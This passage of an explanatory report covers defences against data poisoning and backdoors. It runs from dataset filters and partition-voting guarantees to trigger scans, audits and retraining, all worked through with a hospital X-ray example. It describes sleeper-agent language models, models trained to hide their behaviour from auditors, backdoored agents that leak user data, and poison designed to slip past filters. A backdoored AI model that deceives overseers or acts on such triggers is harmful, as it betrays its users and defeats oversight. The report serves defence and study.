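3. Find the top singular vector v, the direction in which the centred representations are most spread out. It has length 1.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², the squared length of its centred representation along v.
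5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the largest number the defender thinks could be poisoned. Repeat for every label, then train a new network from scratch.

In a small example, eight X-rays are labelled "healthy" and two are poisoned. The network represents each image with only two numbers, and the average of the eight images is (5, 5).

| X-ray | Representation | After centring | Squared distance from the average | Score |
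|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | (8, 8) | (3, 3) | 18 | 18 |
| Poisoned | (8, 8) | (3, 3) | 18 | 18 |
| Healthy but unusual | (8, 2) | (3, −3) | 18 | 0 |
| Healthy | (3, 5) | (−2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Healthy | (3, 5) | (−2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Healthy | (3, 7) | (−2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
| Healthy | (4, 2) | (−1, −3) | 10 | 8 |
| Healthy | (3, 3) | (−2, −2) | 8 | 8 |

Here v is the diagonal direction (0.707, 0.707). The score of a poisoned image is (3 × 0.707 + 3 × 0.707)² = 18. The eight scores add up to 56, the highest total any direction gives. The direction at right angles to v gives a total of 32.

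The unusual healthy X-ray lies exactly as far from the average as the poisoned ones, so a filter based on distance could not tell them apart. The healthy X-ray scores 0 because it lies in a different direction. If the hospital assumes that at most two images are poisoned, it removes three, which are the two poisoned images and one of the healthy ones that scored 8.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if clean and poisoned examples are far enough apart:

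‖μ(clean) − μ(poisoned)‖² ≥ 6σ²/p

Here μ is the average representation of each group, σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, and p is the share of the label's examples that are poisoned. With p at 10%, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and at 1% about 24.5σ. The formula gives a sufficient distance, not the minimum, so the method can succeed with less separation. A small amount of poison is harder to find because a few examples have little effect on the direction of greatest spread.

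Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a label with 5,000 clean ones in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The algorithm removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main tests, and in the worst test it left 57. After retraining, the trigger worked hardly more often than on a network trained without poisoned images. The algorithm failed when they applied it to raw pixels.

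All the poisoned images in those tests had wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried spectral signatures on poisoned images that looked correctly labelled. Each test had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the researchers told the algorithm which label to search. It flagged 135 images per test, but in most tests none of them was poisoned. In the best test it found almost half of the poisoned images. The poisoned images had representations very close to those of clean images, so the algorithm had no separate direction to find.

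Attacks can also work with less poisoned data than these experiments used. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, found that every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Detection in image-text data

TraceGuard, a filter that Li and colleagues published in September 2026, searches the whole dataset for shared patterns that could reveal poisoned examples, without first training a model on the suspect data. A few poisoned examples among many clean ones can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so they should have something in common. They may repeat a phrase, or connect one kind of picture with another kind of text.

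One of its six measurements is called neighbour support. For example i, the program finds the ten images most similar to its image and compares their texts with its own:

support(i) = average similarity between text i and the texts of those ten images

A low value means that similar pictures come with different words. Other measurements count how often a phrase occurs in the dataset, or test whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its neighbours better. Clean examples can also have extreme values, so the program ranks the dataset in five ways and looks for examples near the top of several rankings. It then determines how many to remove without being given the number of poisoned examples.

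Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the filtered data, the attack's success rate was 1% or less in 13 of the 19 cases.

A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still worked 94% of the time, slightly more often than with no filter. Removing all the poisoned examples reduced the success rate to 1.55%, so the ones TraceGuard missed were enough for the attack to work.

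TraceGuard's other weakness is that it can miss small amounts of poison. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoned share for one of the strongest attacks, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four shares they tried below 5%. Carlini and colleagues' attack on LAION-400M used a share of 0.00025%. The TraceGuard results are the best available for this type of data, but they don't show that it could find poison that rare in a web-scale dataset.

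### False alarms in a large dataset

A filter that seems accurate can still produce far too many false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter catches all 250 and is wrong about only 1% of the clean documents, which comes to about a million:

share of flagged documents that are poisoned = 250 / (250 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.025%

Only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged document would need about eight years of full-time work to check them all. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag no more than one clean document in 400,000.

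Running a second filter on the flagged documents would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two such filters, each wrong 1% of the time, would leave only about 10,000 false alarms. In practice, an unusual but harmless document will often set off both.

Developers can avoid the review by deleting everything the filter flags. Losing 1% of a web corpus hardly matters when ordinary filters already discard most of what crawlers collect. The loss matters more if it falls on one kind of material, such as text in a minority dialect or about a rare disease, which the filter may flag because it also looks unusual. Li and colleagues also raise this concern about uneven losses. On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of examples from a single source and 20% from a mixture of sources.

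For the same reason, a flagged example is weak evidence of an attack, so the hospital should not accuse a supplier because of one. The hospital's own task is much easier, because an error rate of 1% on 6,000 X-rays produces 60 false alarms, and a radiologist could look at all of them.

### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker may be able to study a published filter before choosing what to submit. Koh and colleagues tested the five outlier scores against attackers who had done so. These attackers wanted to raise the classifier's overall error rate and could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. Despite the filters, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier and from 12% to 29% for a film review classifier.

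The filters that looked for isolated points missed poisoned examples that were close together, because each had the others as neighbours. The filters based on averages were harder to distort with 3% of the data, but an attacker who could calculate the cut-off could keep poisoned examples just inside it. Discarding the examples that a model fits badly doesn't reliably remove poisoned ones either, because they can have a low loss.

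Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which is more than most real attackers would know. The classifiers were simple linear ones, and the researchers note that some of the poison might have looked odd to a human expert. But they also found that none of the earlier attacks they tried, which were not designed to evade defences, got past the filters. A filter that has stopped only such attacks may fail against an attacker who plans for it.

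Newer filters have the same problem to a lesser degree. When attackers who knew about TraceGuard reworded their poison, it still caught all the poison in two of the three attacks. In the third, it found only 12.67%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. In another test, the attackers changed both words and images, and TraceGuard found almost nothing. But the changes also weakened the attack, whose success rate without a filter fell from 87% to 8%. A filter is useful when evading it weakens the attack, even if that doesn't happen every time.

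A defender could instead train a detector on known poisoned examples. Gupta and Passerone took 500 ordinary photographs and 500 that they had altered with a standard method for fooling classifiers. After training on a tenth of the images, their best detector classified all the rest correctly. But the training and test images were altered with the same method, so the result mainly shows that a detector can recognise a manipulation it was trained on, and an attacker could use a different one.

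### Poison that looks like ordinary contributions

An attacker has more freedom with text, because a useful answer can be written naturally in many ways. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) studies a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers submitted by the public. A malicious contributor wants the finished model to reveal other people's questions. With only 50 poisoned examples, the share of training questions that the researchers could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for one model.

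They then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried to find the poisoned ones with three anomaly detectors for text and a language model instructed to judge each example on points such as relevance, safety and privacy.

The best detector examined only the answers. It found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, for an F1 score of 0.378. Five of the ten combinations of detector and text found no poisoned examples. The judge had an F1 score of 0.024, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Random selection would have done about as well, since 1.9% of the mixture was poisoned.

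The detectors did poorly even though Furukawa and Oprea set them to flag 2% of the examples, knowing that about 2% were poisoned. A real defender would not know this. The poor results make sense because the poisoned examples were sensible mathematics questions and answers with nothing harmful in them. The study covers one kind of attack on one dataset, so other poisoned examples may be easier to find.

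### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a form of influence that a reader cannot see in the data, which they named subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. After training on those lists, a second copy of the model, the student, chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that number lists could also pass on broadly harmful behaviour from a teacher trained to misbehave. In a related experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the German habit also spread through numbers.

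Gisler and colleagues tested whether this also works through paraphrases that keep the meaning of ordinary sentences. They instructed a small OpenAI model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other things. A language-model judge rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a further filter removed words connected with the animal. When the animal was the dolphin, a student model trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose it 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between two and three points for elephants and wolves. For owls, it could have been chance.

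The effect persisted even when a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences hostile to them, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures". The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, although a reviewer who read the paraphrases would expect it to fall.

This finding may not generalise far, because Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, tested only animal preferences and did not have people check the paraphrases. Cloud and colleagues had found that the effect almost disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families.

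Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile even within one model family. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In the open models they studied, the effect was strongest with add-ons of a certain size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student model chose wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it chose them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training and 12.9% without a system prompt.

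This is a serious objection to treating subliminal learning as a dependable method of attack. The question remains open for commercial models, which Nief and colleagues left out because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Developers also can't rely on fragility for protection, because LoRA is common and many products use the same system prompt in training and deployment.

### Eleven defences against one attack

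Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of data filters in *Phantom Transfer*, a study published in February and since revised. They built datasets of short, ordinary answers to everyday requests. Training on these answers gave a model a hidden liking for a chosen target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, even though filters had removed any detectable reference to the target. Unlike subliminal learning, the effect carried over between model families.

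The researchers tested ten defences and a control that removed a random 10% of examples. Some defences used information that no real defender could expect to have. The "informed" versions in the table used knowledge of the target and how the attack worked, or a clean copy of the dataset for comparison. The trained classifier had learned from actual samples of the poison. The figures show how often GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, named the target when asked for its favourite, after training on the treated data. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

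| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
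| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest, an outlier detector | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

None of the defences reliably stopped the attack. The word-frequency filters and the judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same proportion as in clean data. The trained classifier stopped one of four attacks. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

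Paraphrasing worked better than the rest. On this model, it cut the attack's success rate by half or more for three of the four targets, though Draganov and colleagues describe its effect as marginal. It had less effect on the larger GPT-4.1, which still named Catholicism in 44% of its answers and Reagan in 60%.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures compare representations to find a poisoned minority among clean examples. Unless the researchers stated otherwise, every example in their datasets was poisoned, so these methods had no clean majority to use for comparison. Their failure shows that they don't protect a developer whose whole dataset comes from a hostile source, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform on a mostly clean dataset.

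### Where inspection still works

The same word-frequency filter and judge caught much cruder poison. On a dataset with a backdoor triggered by the odd word "BadMagick", both found every poisoned example. The informed judge also caught every example in two datasets designed to give a model a hidden persona or a hidden habit. A stronger judge was given a full description of two more attacks, which hide a code in innocent-looking answers. It removed all 1,035 poisoned examples from one mixture, kept all 1,035 clean ones, and got the same result for the other attack. Inspection forces attackers to use subtler methods, which often have drawbacks for the attacker.

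One drawback for the attacker is that the attack needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. Draganov and colleagues found that its effect depended on this share, whereas Souly and colleagues' attack needed a fixed number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. For a backdoor version, Draganov and colleagues poisoned half of the 50,000 examples. Someone who posts comments on web pages or contributes to a public dataset could not normally poison such a large share.

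Attacks that leave no visible trace also require the attacker to control how the text is produced, because the hidden signal comes from the model that writes it. A company that sells synthetic data has that control, so the danger is greatest when a developer buys a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier. Mixing in data from other sources would weaken at least these attacks.

Knowing the source of data helps even when its content shows no sign of poisoning. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it for unwanted traits. A hospital that bought synthetic medical reports to train a report-writing model could ask the supplier which model wrote each report and what instructions it was given. The hospital could then question that model directly, which may reveal a bias that no reader would find in the reports. But a hostile supplier could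 lie about the model or the instructions, and questioning might miss a trait that appears only with a trigger. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the model trained on the data.

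## Training and testing methods that limit what poisoned data can do

Some poisoned examples will get past any inspection of the data. Developers can still reduce the damage by limiting how much each example can influence the model during training, and by testing the finished model for hidden behaviour.

### Ensembles in the official guidance

Both guidance documents recommend ensembles, which are groups of models that work on the same problem. NSA suggests using the models' consensus, so that the majority can override a few poisoned ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests comparing the models' outputs and investigating any model that differs from the rest, though it adds that the extra resources may not be practical for lower-risk uses.

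The protection depends on training the models on data that doesn't overlap, which neither document mentions. Ten classifiers trained on the same 6,000 X-rays would all learn the same backdoor and vote for the attacker's answer. Comparing outputs also can't reveal a backdoor unless the image contains the trigger, because a model with a backdoor otherwise gives the same answers as clean models.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

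Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned the idea into a method with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Calculate a number from each training example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of k groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Show each new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

Each example's group depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different group. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples and fix the random settings, so that the same group always produces the same model. Adding or removing one example therefore affects one group, one model and at most one vote.

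Suppose the hospital trains 100 models. For a particular X-ray, 70 vote "collapsed lung", 20 vote "healthy" and 10 vote "unclear". Each vote that an attacker moves from "collapsed lung" to "healthy" reduces the lead by two. After 25 such changes the vote is tied at 45 each. If ties go to "collapsed lung", the answer survives 25 changes, and if they go to "healthy", it survives 24. The general formula is:

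changes tolerated = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

Here n₁ is the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for the runner-up. The value of t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner.

The guarantee holds however the attacker designs the examples, because it assumes the worst case, that a single example can control a model's vote. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, since the new version may fall into a different group. A limit of 25 changes therefore covers only 12 altered images.

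Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the method also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger cannot fool models trained on clean data. The hospital would have to count the votes on the X-ray that carries the trigger. A large enough lead shows that the poison did not change the answer, though the answer could still be wrong.

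### The cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and that the guarantee covers for a given number of changes. The table's last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
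| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

The number of changes tolerated can never exceed half the number of models, so a strong guarantee needs many models, which leaves less training data for each. With 50 models, each one learns from about 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs and is right only 56% of the time by itself, while a single network trained on the whole set can exceed 90%. The hospital would give up a lot of accuracy for protection against nine added or removed images, far fewer than the 250 or 500 that Tran and colleagues added to the same dataset to create their backdoors.

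The method works much better when only the labels are in doubt, as they are if the hospital sends its own X-rays to an annotation firm. Each model can then learn general features from all the unlabelled images and needs only its own share of the labels. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 1,000 such models had an ordinary accuracy of 89.0% and tolerated 392 wrong labels for half the test images. That is 0.8% of the labels, slightly below the 1% in the example where an annotator mislabels 60 of 6,000 X-rays.

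Training several narrow networks can take less time than training one full-sized network. Wang and Feizi trained 16 narrower networks on 1.28 million small images in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. The 16 networks were slower to use, taking 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, compared with 15 seconds for the full-sized network.

### Attempts to improve the guarantee

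The assumption that one wrong label can change a model's vote is usually too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many wrong labels each model can withstand, then find the smallest number of label changes that would alter the ensemble's answer. On CIFAR-10, ten models assessed this way tolerated 26.5% more wrong labels in the median case than 1,000 models assessed under the old assumption, and using fewer models leaves more data for each. The result covers only wrong labels, and the main experiments use a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks, so the hospital could not simply apply the figure to its own classifier.

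Some data is too sparse to divide into many groups. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied models that classify items using the links between them. When an attacker could change both labels and links, the data could in practice be split into only about ten groups, which left hardly any guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poisoned data any training method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of that limit when its models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Larger gains would then have to come from models that need fewer examples rather than from a better voting scheme.

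### Voting with language models

Changing one token in a language model's output can change everything after it, and the same answer can be worded in many harmless ways. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore offers two guarantees, one that the output stays exactly the same and another that an attacker cannot make the ensemble produce a particular harmful output.

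The largest test used 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing software tools, divided into 500 groups of 100. A separate copy of a language model with 1 billion parameters was fine-tuned on each group, and the 500 copies were combined into an ensemble. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

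This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

Extending the method to pretraining would make the models too small to work well. A guarantee against 250 inserted documents needs at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Dividing the largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiment, 260 billion tokens, among 500 models would leave each with 520 million. At the experiment's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Models that small write poorly, and voting cannot give them abilities that none of them has.

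A smaller ensemble can still give useful protection beyond what anyone can prove. Ghitu and Wicker tried an attack that poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, far more than their guarantee covered. In one case, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% against a single model to 5.7% against an ensemble of 20. The finding that many backdoors need a fixed number of examples may help explain this. If a backdoor needs 250 documents and a developer divides the data among ten models, each gets about 25 of them. An attacker who knew the assignment rule could send all 250 to one model, but would gain only one of the ten votes.

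### What each test of a finished model requires

An organisation that downloads a model cannot change how it was trained, so it has to rely on testing. But *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that "sleeper agents", language models with a backdoor triggered by something as innocent as the current year, pass standard safety evaluations. More specialised tests need different kinds of access.

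| Test | What the tester needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on trusted examples | Permission to submit inputs | Errors on inputs like those in the test |
| Behavioural audit | Permission to submit prompts, and the model's files for some tools | Hidden behaviour that the auditor manages to provoke |
| Trigger scan | The model's files | The trigger, or something close to it |
| Comparison with a reference model | The files of both models, and enough computing power for fine-tuning | Subjects on which the suspect model works differently |
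| Probe | The model's internal activations while it runs | Signs that a backdoor is active |

A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet can usually run only the tests that don't need files. It would have to ask the provider for the results of the other tests.

### Scanning for triggers

Trigger-reconstruction methods search for an input pattern that pushes the model towards a particular answer. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), these methods may work for classifiers with few labels, such as the hospital's. They struggle with language models, which choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step.

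Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, narrow the search by exploiting the tendency of language models to memorise training data:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor.
2. Collect the pieces of text that recur in this output.
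3. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions and look for signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt has unusually little connection to the trigger inside the model, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the normal answer.
4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat a fixed hateful phrase, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, so an organisation scanning thousands of models might still get many false alarms.

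The scanner detected between 67% and 100% of the backdoored models in each of four groups. A rival method, BAIT, detected between 43% and 92% in the three groups for which it finished within a day. Another, ICLScan, detected between 0% and 67%, even though it has to be told what the hidden behaviour is.

The models in these tests had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning. The results are therefore weaker evidence about backdoors planted by a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining corpus, because the model may not have memorised those documents as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that the scanner may miss triggers that vary with the context, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner has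 not been tried on models that handle images as well as text, and recommends it as one defence among several.

### Comparison with a trusted model

A defender who has a similar model from a trusted source can compare its internal activations with the suspect model's, but many of the differences will be harmless because the models had different training. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) remove most of these harmless differences by fine-tuning the trusted model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and examines the ones on which they still differ most.

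In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the gap between the models was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with less than four on similar prompts that did not trigger the backdoor. A backdoor that needed two conditions at once was harder to detect, because the gap was only seven standard deviations above that average when both conditions were met and nearly four on prompts that nearly met them.

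Haselhorst and colleagues scored how well the method ranked prompts related to the backdoor at the top of its list, where 1 is a perfect order. Across eight backdoors, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The method therefore gives a reviewer useful leads, but the scores are not rates of detection or false alarms. The researchers also chose a few groups of test prompts for their closeness to the triggers, on the assumption that any large collection would contain similar ones. A defender with no prompts close to the trigger might see nothing.

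The method does not depend on memorisation, which is an advantage over Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own. They also tried training a suspect model to evade their test, but this weakened the backdoor. The main practical difficulty is finding a clean reference model.

### Probes and behavioural audits

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that recognised when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a prompt with the trigger almost always scored higher than one without it. Some of these probes needed no examples of the trigger. A hospital could use a probe to block an answer even if an earlier scan had missed the backdoor.

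These results come from models whose backdoors the researchers already knew about. Recognising a trigger also does not guarantee being able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Certain internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the change of language.

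Behavioural audits question a model to try to provoke hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, trained them not to confess, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent, so a developer should test the whole audit procedure on models with known hidden behaviours before trusting it.

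Success also depended heavily on how the model had learned the hidden behaviour. Behaviour learned from documents was easier to find than behaviour learned from demonstrations, and training the model more thoroughly not to confess made the behaviour harder to find. An audit may therefore fail against a careful attacker even if it has succeeded on other models. A trigger made of random characters is especially hard to find, since an auditor is unlikely to type it by chance.

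### Drift and poisoning

A deployed model can get worse without any attack because its inputs drift away from its training data. For example, a hospital might buy a scanner that produces brighter images, or begin to treat older patients. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data. This would be a mistake if the cause were poisoning and the recent data came from the attacker, so operators need to tell drift from poisoning.

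The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. The rule fails when a supplier switches units, because the data changes abruptly without an attack. It can also fail when a model keeps learning from its users, because an attacker could gradually poison it and the result would look like drift.

The rule does not catch a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose the classifier reads 10,000 X-rays a month and gets 90% of them right. If an attacker puts the trigger on five X-rays and the classifier gets all five wrong, it makes on average 4.5 more mistakes than before, and accuracy falls from 90% to 89.955%. Chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by about 0.3 percentage points, more than six times as much, so all five patients could be harmed without any visible change on a graph of accuracy.

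A backdoor in a language model can also work reliably while barely changing the model's test scores. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents with a backdoor that sends users' data to an attacker. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time, but the models' scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%. With triggers of two or more words, the backdoor activated on at most 0.3% of ordinary requests.

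When accuracy does change, it is more useful to ask whether the model or its inputs have changed. The hospital can keep a fixed set of test X-rays with trusted labels and run it regularly:

- If the score stays the same while accuracy on new patients falls, the new images are probably different, because of drift, a faulty data feed or doctored inputs.
- If the score falls after retraining, the hospital should examine the data added since the previous version.
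- If the score changes when nobody has retrained the model, someone may have altered its file or the software that runs it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre stresses that the comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data, so the hospital should store and sign that set separately. This procedure can explain a visible change, but finding a backdoor still requires a scan, an audit or the discovery of a doctored input.

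### Tracing the poison and retraining

Once the hospital finds poisoned data, it should stop using the affected model and go back to an earlier version. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of model versions that have passed verification and testing, which makes this quick. But the previous version may contain the same backdoor if the poisoned data arrived months ago, so the hospital needs its provenance log to find out when the data arrived and which versions used it.

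Investigators should also be able to use the log to trace the supplier and everything else it contributed. Other models may have used the same data, or may be fine-tuned copies of the poisoned model. Doctors would need to review X-rays that the model analysed while it was compromised, starting with any that carry the trigger.

The most dependable repair is to remove the poisoned data and train again from a point before that data had any influence. The hospital would return to the original pretrained model and fine-tune it on the cleaned X-rays. If the pretrained model itself was poisoned, the hospital has to replace it. With Deep Partition Aggregation, only the models whose groups contained poisoned examples need retraining. If the hospital knows the trigger, it should always test the new model with it.

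### Removing a backdoor by further training

Pretraining a large language model again may cost too much, so developers would like to remove a backdoor by training the existing model further. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Training on such prompts could even teach the model to hide its backdoor better. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes how attackers can help a backdoor survive later fine-tuning by choosing a trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning normal tasks change the model in similar ways.

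*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more specialised training method that disturbs the model's internal activations. This method removed backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments to test whether defenders could remove an unknown backdoor from an agent by making it unlearn a known one. They started with an agent that already had a backdoor, such as one that made it transfer money when it saw a certain range of internet addresses. They then planted a second backdoor with a trigger they had chosen, and trained the agent to behave normally when it saw that trigger.

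Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In the other cases, the original backdoor survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. The unlearning step removed most of the surviving backdoors. In 35 of the 40 runs for which Huang and colleagues report this step, the original attack then worked less than 5% of the time. When the original backdoors were planted in groups of two to four, planting a further one erased only about 36% of them.

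All these experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters, and the original backdoors were not designed to survive further training. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the model's internal activations after its behaviour returned to normal. Most importantly, Huang and colleagues could measure their success because they knew the original trigger. A defender who doesn't know it can't confirm that the backdoor is gone, so retraining from clean data is safer whenever the organisation can afford it.

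## What an audit of outside datasets and libraries should involve

Hash checks, data filters and model tests each catch some problems and miss others. An audit runs them in sequence and ends with a decision to adopt an outside dataset or library, adopt it with conditions, or reject it. The audit should happen before the dataset or library reaches the machines that train models, because removing poisoned data later usually means retraining the model.

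The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends most of the checks below but leaves each organisation to set its own priorities. The quickest checks come first, so that staff can reject an unsuitable component before they spend time testing it.

| Step | Question | Evidence that counts | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the components | Which datasets, models and libraries does the system use, in which versions? | A list made from the lock file and from a record of what the training program downloads | A component that nobody can identify |
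| 2. Establish control | Who made each one, and who can change it now? | Named makers and maintainers, a list of people with access | Content that outsiders can still change, with no fixed copy |
| 3. Read the documentation | Where did the data and labels come from? | Statements that staff can check against the files | Documents that contradict the files, or no account of the labels |
| 4. Quarantine and test | What does it do when someone opens or runs it? | Scan results and a log of its activity on an isolated machine | Code or network connections that nobody can explain |
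| 5. Inspect samples by source | Are the content and labels right? | A second opinion from someone who has not seen the original labels | Too many errors, or errors concentrated in one source |
| 6. Review code and known flaws | Could an attacker exploit the software? | The component list compared with a database of published flaws | A serious flaw that attackers could reach, with no fix |
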